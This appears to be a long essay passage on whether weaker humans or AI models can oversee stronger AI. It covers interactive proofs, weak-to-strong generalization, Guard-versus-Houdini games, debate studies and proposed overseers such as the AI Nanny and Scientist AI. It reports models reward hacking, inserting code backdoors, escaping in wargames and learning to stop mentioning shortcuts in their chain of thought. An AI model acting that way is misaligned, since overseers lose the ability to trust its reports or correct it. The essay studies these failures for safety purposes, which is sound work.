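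Not every answer can be checked this easily. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak verifier can check many more answers if it can ask the prover, the party supplying them, unpredictable questions. They called this an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may try to cheat.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives a simple example. A verifier who can't tell red from green has two wallets that look identical to her. A prover claims that one is red and the other green, and she wants to know whether he can see a difference.

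1. The prover tells her which wallet is which.
2. She puts both behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. She shows them again and asks him which is the red one.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new toss each time.

If he sees a difference, he is right every time. If the wallets look the same to him as well, he can only guess, and he survives each round with probability one half. His chance of surviving 100 rounds is then (1/2)^100, or about 8 in 10^31. More intelligence doesn't help him, because the answer depends on a coin toss he can't see.

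This number is the chance that a false claim would pass the test. The chance that a claim which passed is false is different, because it also depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. The number is correct only if the tosses are fair and secret. If the prover can see the verifier's hands in a mirror, even 100 correct answers are no evidence for the claim.

The test also shows only that the prover can tell the wallets apart, not that they have different colours. A prover who is colour-blind himself could pass if one wallet had a scratch on it. A superintelligence might exploit this kind of gap between what a test measures and what people want to know.

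The same idea works for much harder questions. In one protocol that Carlson outlines, the prover claims to know how many solutions an enormous logical puzzle has. The verifier could never count them herself, so she asks about a series of increasingly simple versions of the puzzle, which she chooses partly at random. If the first claim was false, the prover will almost certainly have to make another false claim to stay consistent with it, and then another. Eventually the puzzle is so simple that the verifier can work out the answer herself and catch the lie.

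Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. This weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments. He uses chess to argue that supervision can be hopeless even when the number of possibilities is finite, because no monitor could go through all the positions. With an interactive proof, the monitor doesn't have to. On a larger board with a limit on the number of moves, a powerful enough prover could convince a fast verifier that White can force a win. This shows what a weak verifier can do in principle, but the prover would still need an astronomical amount of computing, so nobody could do this for real chess today.

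A verifier becomes even more powerful when it can question two provers separately, as police do with suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions start. Two AI systems on the same network might not meet that condition.

### Proofs from AI that people don't have to trust

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on the best known approximate methods is intractable. One such problem is dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. Experts had tried to settle the conjecture for more than twenty years. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it on 6 October 2026. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof uses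 a completely new construction.

OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel could not have found any part of the proof, but its result doesn't depend on the prover's charm, persistence or reputation. Checking can also be quick. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October, and it was in Lean the next day.

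This is a real but narrow exception to step 1. Suppose an AI system tried to get mathematicians to accept a false theorem. They could refuse anything that Lean rejects, and the system's intelligence wouldn't help unless it found a bug in the kernel or tampered with the computer. A much less capable checker would be enforcing a limit on a more capable system against that system's aims. But the limit covers only which theorems people accept. The same system could write valid proofs and also steal money, which Lean would not detect.

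People also still have to read the statement being proved. Lean's ordinary subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks like a famous conjecture but means something else, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Even when a computer has checked an AI's proof, it still matters who checked the theorem's wording and whether the proof relies on any extra axioms.

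All these methods work only on formally stated questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, where mathematicians agree exactly what would make it true. Nobody has stated "This system will not harm people" that way, because nobody has a precise definition of harm that covers everything people care about. Carlson, who wants to use interactive proofs to establish that AI is safe, concedes that the field has no precise definition of safety and that people can't yet turn ethical principles in general into exact axioms.

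Part of the problem may still have a formal statement. "This program never sends data outside the building" is much easier to state formally than "this program is good", and how far such statements can go towards making an AI system safe depends on the system and its surroundings. But much of what people would want an overseer to judge, such as whether a research plan is dangerous or a report is misleading, has no formal statement. There is no theorem to rely on for those judgments, so the only way to find out how well a weaker checker makes them is to measure it.

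## Measure how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test whether people could oversee one. Instead, researchers have a weaker overseer, a person or a smaller AI model, supervise or judge a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They compare the result with what a perfect supervisor would have achieved. So far, weaker overseers have often been useful, but they make far too many mistakes to be trusted with a superintelligence.

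### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

The best-known version comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, the team did three things:

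1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. It got many of them wrong.
2. They trained a large model on these flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The team's main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct ones. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The performance gap recovered is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. If the student copied all of its supervisor's mistakes, it would also get 60% right, and the gap recovered would be 0%.

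The student did better than its supervisor in nearly every setting, probably because a large model has already learned a lot about tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The labels only have to indicate which task to perform, and a few wrong ones don't erase what the model has learned. Larger students were even less likely than smaller ones to repeat their supervisor's errors.

The share of the gap that students recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the most worrying result, because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

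Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With the invented numbers above, 80% recovery would mean that 84% of answers were correct and about one in six were still wrong, though people sometimes misread such a figure as 80% accuracy.

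The method also works by making the student less likely to follow its supervisor when they disagree. This is useful when the supervisor has misread a film review, but it is what people fear when the disagreement is about what the student should be aiming at. These experiments show that a weak supervisor can draw out what a strong model knows, which is different from enforcing a limit on it.

Later work has mostly explained the effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the student's errors depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on what the training rewards. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels, because the student starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Accuracy often rose, then fell before the student had gone through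 the data once.

Two theoretical papers, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), focus on the knowledge the student brings from its earlier training. If that knowledge explains the effect, the effect may not carry over to superintelligence. GPT-4's training data included human answers to questions much like the test questions, so good answers were easy to draw out, but no superhuman answers exist to train a future model on. However, Burns and colleagues found that a weak image classifier could teach a stronger model that had never been trained on labels, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen similar answers.

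They were also concerned that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what people will say. If people train it on their own judgements, it may learn to give the answer they would give, including their mistakes, even when it could give the correct one. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models, so this failure may be more common in a superintelligence than it was in the experiments.

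### How success changes with the gap

The large models in those experiments had no reason to outwit their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sets up games in which a stronger model, called the Houdini, tries to get past an overseer, called the Guard. Max Tegmark, who popularised the comparison with tigers, is a co-author.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

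1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. The team compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The comparison shows how much extra general ability helps each side.

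| Game | What the Guard has to do | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help the other villagers find the secret killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that the Houdini put in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
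| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do |

Debaters gain little from being more capable because their opponents improve too. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding one that did. A single measure of how well weak models oversee strong ones would therefore be misleading, because which side has the advantage depends on the task.

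Engels and colleagues also calculated whether it would help to use a chain of overseers, in which people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. If the game favours Guards by 400 points, the Houdini is 400 points ahead at the game, and the Guard wins 9% of the time.

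With four steps of 200 points each, the Guard at each step is 200 points ahead at the game and wins 76% of the time. The chance that all four win is 0.76^4, or about 33%. That is much better than 9%, but with ten steps the chance falls to about 23%, because there are more places to fail. If the game doesn't favour Guards at all, a single step is best.

Using the ratings from their games, the team estimated the success rate of the best possible chain when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and the rates fell for stronger Houdinis. Debate's rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. For comparison, the paper cites an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

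These figures come from extending the fitted lines, so they are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In the Backdoor Code games the team ran, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. Chatbot Arena ratings are also a rough measure of ability, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a clever one.

The calculation for chains may be too optimistic in two other ways. It treats a Houdini that loses to its Guard as fit to be the next Guard, but catching a model's backdoor doesn't make the model trustworthy. It also multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent, but a dishonest model that gets through becomes the overseer of the next one and might deliberately let it through.

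### Debates with a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The proposal draws on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier can catch a powerful liar.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, and recruited roughly as many people who started with a false belief about the subject as with a true one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a question about American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude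 Opus 4.5 then debated the question in three short rounds.

Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser instead argued for an assigned answer, which was false half the time. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

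Debate clearly helped these people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more accurate, with 75% correct, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it should, because that adviser has to argue for whichever side it is given, and people could instead consult one that is free to give its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping human judges, and none did better overall than letting them ask a strong model with that freedom. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which an oversight method had beaten this arrangement with human judges and a modern leading model. Carro and colleagues' result doesn't provide one. However, a model that gives its own answer is a good adviser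 only if it is honest, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether it is.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because the models already knew something about the subjects, although the paper's title could suggest that people were the better judges.

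Adding more AI judges didn't help much either, especially when they were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. A company that checks an AI system with many copies of one overseer may therefore get much less protection than it would expect from the number of copies.

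AI judges have done well in other studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the second copy raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

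The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge actually checked its objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less themselves once a critic had given an opinion. With five pairings this is still a hypothesis, but it makes sense, because a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input is nearly useless unless the judge works through that input.

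In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. The critic still made the judge much better at judging solutions, mainly by giving it reasons to reject wrong ones. This is good evidence that a weaker overseer can check work it can't do itself. Rounds of argument after the first objection made no measurable difference.

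Researchers have also begun to use debate in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate makes models cheat less than ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge that does well in a test may do worse after a model has had thousands of attempts to learn what persuades it.

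### When a model stops writing down its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a weaker overseer a big advantage. It is hard to find a trick in a thousand lines of code, but much easier if the model has written that it is planning one. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was very effective at catching a more advanced model's reward hacking this way. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

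This works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and an unmentioned shortcut could still earn a reward.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

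If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 888 to about 801. An overseer who read only the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly. One who only counted suspicious words would think it had shrunk by more than half.

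In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The model didn't need to plan to deceive people, because training rewarded it for succeeding without mentioning the hacks.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. At the end of it, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still useful. Google cited the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

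Companies can still train against a model's reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the system that calculated its rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. When a company cites clean reasoning as evidence that a model is safe, it's worth asking whether the reasoning affected the model's rewards and whether anyone checked the model's actions separately.

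### How hard the stronger side tried

In most of these experiments, the stronger model wasn't resisting as hard as it could. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study came from a company that trains its models to be truthful, so the team had to add a rule to stop the debater defending the false answer from drifting towards the truth. Engels and colleagues' Houdinis tried to escape because they were instructed to, and in Wargames they only told a narrator, another AI model, what they would do. People could often spot the hidden faults in Backdoor Code at a glance.

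Failures of oversight are therefore more informative than successes. A Guard that loses to a model playing the Houdini role will probably also lose to an equally capable model that is actually trying to win, but a Guard may win because the model played the role badly. Debate also assumes that the two debaters remain opponents. Two superintelligent debaters might do better by agreeing on what to tell the judge, and these experiments did not test that.

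Some of the low success rates may also reflect how little the overseers had to work with. The human judges had to decide after reading a few hundred words. People overseeing a real system could take weeks, run experiments, look inside the network and demand a simpler answer.

Every experiment also depended on knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to calculate the gap recovered, and Elasky and colleagues could tell that a critic was better than the judge because they could check the solutions. Neither measurement will be possible when a superintelligence proposes something that no person can evaluate. Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren supervise today's best models while adults who know the answers score the results. This would at least show whether human mistakes mislead a strong model more than a small model's mistakes do.

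Even with a perfect answer key, we wouldn't know how far to extrapolate. Engels and colleagues' main estimates assume a 400-point Elo gap between chatbots, and nobody knows how many points ahead of people a superintelligence would be. If it were 1,200 points ahead at whatever game decided the outcome, a lone Guard would have about one chance in a thousand of winning, according to the Elo formula.

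## Specify the AI that would oversee other AI

Weaker overseers still make many mistakes, which can make a stronger one appealing. Proposals for a stronger overseer range from systems that would govern the whole planet to systems that would only check what one company's AI is about to do.

### From world ruler to filter

The most general version is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify, so a singleton doesn't have to be an AI.

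A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone. Such an overseer may be able to overrule every government on Earth even if it intervenes only once a decade, so it is easy to mistake for a weak system. Judging its power requires checking what it could do, rather than how often its builders expect it to act.

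If a country adopts a disastrous policy, other countries can overtake it and some of its people can leave. A bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, and its people would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom thinks that with good enough surveillance and other security technology, a singleton might last forever.

The AI Nanny is meant to be temporary. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a system that would protect people from dangerous technology while they work out how to create a friendly superintelligence. Its main components are:

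- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars
- strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- an instruction to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

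The Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which goes far beyond overseeing AI. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested it had misunderstood its goals. A year later, Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a Nanny that would permanently prevent dramatically superhuman AI.

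Tegmark's Gatekeeper has a much narrower goal. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence that would interfere only as much as necessary to stop anyone from creating another one. People could still have helpful robots of slightly less than human intelligence, but technological progress would be "forever stymied". The Gatekeeper would still need considerable power, because it would have to find and defeat every attempt to build a rival. In Tegmark's 1984 scenario, a human-led surveillance state serves much the same purpose by banning certain AI research.

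Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) explain in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that people want an overseer because making one AI system safe doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. In their "one AI" class of solutions, the first superintelligence, or one that many countries build together, prevents all others. In their "AI police" class, many AI systems monitor each other and jointly stop any that starts to grow without limit.

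A police force of AIs with different goals is less vulnerable to a mistake in any one of them. But the AIs could go to war with each other, or one could come to dominate the rest.

Turchin and colleagues also describe much less intelligent overseers. The simplest is a surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI without understanding much about it. Such a system may be enough before a superintelligence exists, when an overseer only has to stop people from building one.

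### Scientist AI

Of the projects now in development, Scientist AI is the closest to these proposals. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, launched in Montreal in 2025. Scientist AI is meant to predict what will happen without having any preference about the outcome. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. LawZero aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

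Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to install a software update on a hospital's computers. The predictor estimates the chance of serious harm at 1 in 1,000 without the update and 1 in 100 with it, so the update raises the odds of harm about tenfold. If the operators have set the guardrail to block anything that more than doubles the odds, the agent can't install the update.

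*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep goals out of the predictor. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing and may pick up human drives from it. Scientist AI's training data would instead separate facts from claims. A sentence such as "I must survive" would be recorded as "this author wrote that he must survive", so the predictor would learn to explain the statement rather than imitate it. Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so it would have no direct incentive to steer people.

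The paper proves a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

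I made up those two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real numbers should be small because a harmful plan would need many wrong predictions that fit together, and training doesn't reward that. This is plausible, but the proof can't show how small the numbers are in a real system. The proof also depends on labelling the training data correctly, and the paper gives requirements for doing this but no finished method.

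The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also doesn't cover queries designed to fool the predictor. This is a serious gap for an overseer, since a rogue AI would try to make its plans look harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, acknowledged that a guardrail might not guarantee safety if the other AI hides its goals. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

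LawZero is still building the system. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. A secret laboratory could choose not to attach it, so Scientist AI would do only part of an overseer's job. Bengio told AFP that people must also manage AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

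### Detecting, judging and stopping

An overseer of the whole world's AI development would have three tasks, which need very different things.

| Task | Information | Ability | Physical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting dangerous projects | Where the chips and data centres are, and what they are running | Telling a disguised project from ordinary computing | Sensors, inspectors and access to private networks |
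| Judging them | Code, training data, plans and test results | Predicting how an unfinished AI system will behave | Almost none, if others carry out the verdicts |
| Stopping them | Who runs the project and where the backups are | Acting quickly without starting a wider conflict | Control over electricity, chips or networks, and possibly armed force |

Dangerous AI is easiest to detect while it needs rare equipment. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world had about 200 chip factories, and thousands of large data centres and similar sites. An inspectorate could watch that many places without being superintelligent. But if researchers learned to train the same system with a hundredth of the computing power, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need only 1,000. The overseer would then have to watch far more places, including many that do ordinary work such as weather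 forecasting.

Judging projects is harder than it sounds because most are harmless. If ten of 100,000 AI projects were dangerous and an overseer classified 99% of each kind correctly, it would catch about ten dangerous projects but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged project in a hundred would be dangerous. If the overseer's errors were independent, it would still have nearly a 10% chance of missing at least one dangerous project. A claim of 99% accuracy is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how many false alarms to expect and what happens to the people wrongly accused.

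An overseer is most dangerous when it has to stop a project. Within one country, the police can usually cut off a data centre's electricity. But Turchin and colleagues warn that shutting down a rival nuclear power's data centre could be an act of war. Even a plan to build an overseer that would do this might provoke a pre-emptive strike. They therefore think that building an AI Nanny might first require a world government, or at least a large coalition willing to force the remaining countries to comply.

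The researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes between proactive and reactive overseers. A proactive overseer prevents other AIs from being built, even by attacking first. A reactive one lets people build them and steps in only to limit the danger. The reactive overseer may have the harder task, because it may have to defeat a superintelligence that already exists, whereas a proactive one may only have to switch off some computers.

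The three jobs could be divided. Inspectors could do the detecting, a predictor such as Scientist AI could do the judging, and governments could do the stopping, so no AI would need to control an army. If Scientist AI did everything itself, it would need cameras, robots and plans for using them, which would restore the affordances and goal-directedness that LawZero wants to limit.

Dividing the work keeps humans involved, but it doesn't guarantee that they make the decisions. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a laboratory will create a lethal AI next week, and no human can follow its reasoning. The government can either raid the laboratory based on the forecast or risk ignoring it. If the government always acts on the forecasts, the predictor in effect decides whom to raid, even though it has no weapons.

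### Who controls the overseer?

Goertzel calls his Nanny mildly superhuman, by which he means roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. This is the same gap as in the gorilla problem. To explain how the Nanny would notice a rival technology in time, Goertzel asks readers to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The chimpanzees in this comparison represent humans, including the people who built the Nanny.

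The central difficulty with the proposal is that humans can't control the overseer if a less capable agent can never control a more capable one. The only way around this is to prove the overseer safe before launch instead of relying on control afterward. An airline that finds a crack in a wing can ground the plane, but the builders of an overseer that nobody can stop would have to rule out every serious flaw in advance. How much they could prove depends on what they can state precisely.

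If humans can sometimes control a more capable system, they may be able to control other advanced AI systems directly, and the argument no longer shows that only an overseer could do it. Supporters' best answer is that control might be possible but too unreliable to repeat thousands of times. If each of 1,000 superintelligent systems had an independent 0.1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%. It could therefore make sense to put all the available care into a single system that prevents the rest. That system would need an exceptionally low failure rate, because no other would be strong enough to stop it.

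Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two early writers on AI risk, doubted that a Nanny would be any easier to make safe. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports their objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel's own list supports this objection. To avoid whatever a strong majority of informed people would oppose, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think about plans they have never heard of. A system that could do this reliably, and aimed to respect their views, would already have much of what people mean by an aligned AI.

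Goertzel replies that his Nanny would change little, so it avoids the hardest part of building a friendly superintelligence, which is keeping its goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself. He is right that this removes one difficult problem, but the builders would still have to give the Nanny the right goals initially.

In 2011, Goertzel expected advanced AI to have goals that programmers could write down explicitly. He accepted that "nannifying" an AI might be harder if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented things. The developers of today's neural networks have only a weak understanding of this, so his reason for optimism doesn't apply to them.

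Goertzel's answer to the fear that the Nanny would seek power is also weak. He argues that Omohundro's drives apply mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have none. But Russell's coffee robot has no rivals either, and it still has a reason to disable its off switch. Goertzel also instructs the Nanny to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and a device for switching it off could be one of those technologies.

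Goertzel doesn't claim that the plan is safe. He accepts that the Nanny could misunderstand its goals, including the goal of listening to people who tell it so. When he imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after launch, his whole reply is "Oops." His case for taking the risk rests on five premises:

1. People can't realistically halt technological progress.
2. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources.
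3. Humans will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that will predictably turn out well.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable.

Goertzel compares the Nanny to government, which he also finds odious but necessary. The comparison leaves out that people can vote governments out or overthrow them. Muehlhauser and Salamon dispute the fourth premise, on which Goertzel's case depends heavily. If a safe Nanny is nearly as hard to build as a friendly superintelligence, it can't give people time to solve the harder problem. The first premise, that nobody can halt progress, is also hard to reconcile with a plan to have a machine hold progress back for up to 200 years. Goertzel would presumably say that only a machine could do it, but then his case depends on how the machine's risks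 compare with those of human efforts to slow AI down.

### Staying ahead of everyone else

An overseer that is strong enough at launch may be too weak ten years later. If its rivals keep improving, it must either improve itself or hold them back.

Each improvement could alter the overseer's goals, so a proof about the original version might not apply to the next one. Goertzel avoids this by forbidding rapid self-improvement, so his Nanny has to restrain everyone else. If it started three years ahead of its rivals and never improved, it would have to slow their progress to 1.5% of the normal speed to keep its lead for 200 years. That is close to a complete freeze on AI research, and perhaps on research in other fields that could lead to better AI.

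An overseer could rely partly on other advantages. For example, if it controlled all the chip factories, it might defeat a project run by a more intelligent AI that had only a few old computers. But this advantage comes from denying chips to others, so the overseer would still be holding rivals back.

Guardrails have a milder version of the same problem. According to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, LawZero ultimately wants guardrails at least as intelligent and capable as the leading models they monitor. As a nonprofit, LawZero would then have to keep pace with the richest AI companies or persuade them to build the guardrails. If it fell behind, its guardrails would be weaker than the models they monitor and would have the problems that experiments have already found with weaker overseers.

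Goertzel's plan makes the difficulty worse because the Nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Somebody has to develop that AI while the Nanny is suppressing dangerous technology, and then decide whether the new AI is safe. If the Nanny decides, a less intelligent agent will be judging a more intelligent one, which is theuation the Nanny was supposed to spare humans.

### Would an AI create something stronger than itself?

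The economist Joshua Gans noticed that AI systems might have a control problem of their own. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. In this world, switching on an AI creates a control problem when three things are true:

1. The new AI wants something different from its creator.
2. It wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold between them.
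3. It is stronger than its creator.

Gans considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which cannot seize resources. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI could create such a specialist to get more metal, but the specialist would be stronger and would seek resources for itself, so it would take the metal the paperclip AI already has. A paperclip AI that can predict this will leave the specialist switched off. It may still create research AIs, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them.

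If Gans is right, some of the AIs that people fear would choose to stay weak, and an overseer would be less necessary. But the result depends heavily on his assumptions. Gans himself says that the danger returns if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goals. An AI might also make an exact copy of itself and give the copy more computing power. The copy would have the same goals as its creator, so the first condition would fail and the copy would pose little threat to its creator.

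The model also assumes that betrayal is certain. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips alone, and a power-seeking specialist has a 2% chance of staying loyal and bringing it enough metal for 100,000. The gamble yields 2,000 paperclips on average, so an AI that cares only about the average will take it. Similarly, many AI researchers believe they may be unable to control a superintelligence, yet companies keep trying to build one because they expect large rewards and worry that a competitor will get there first.

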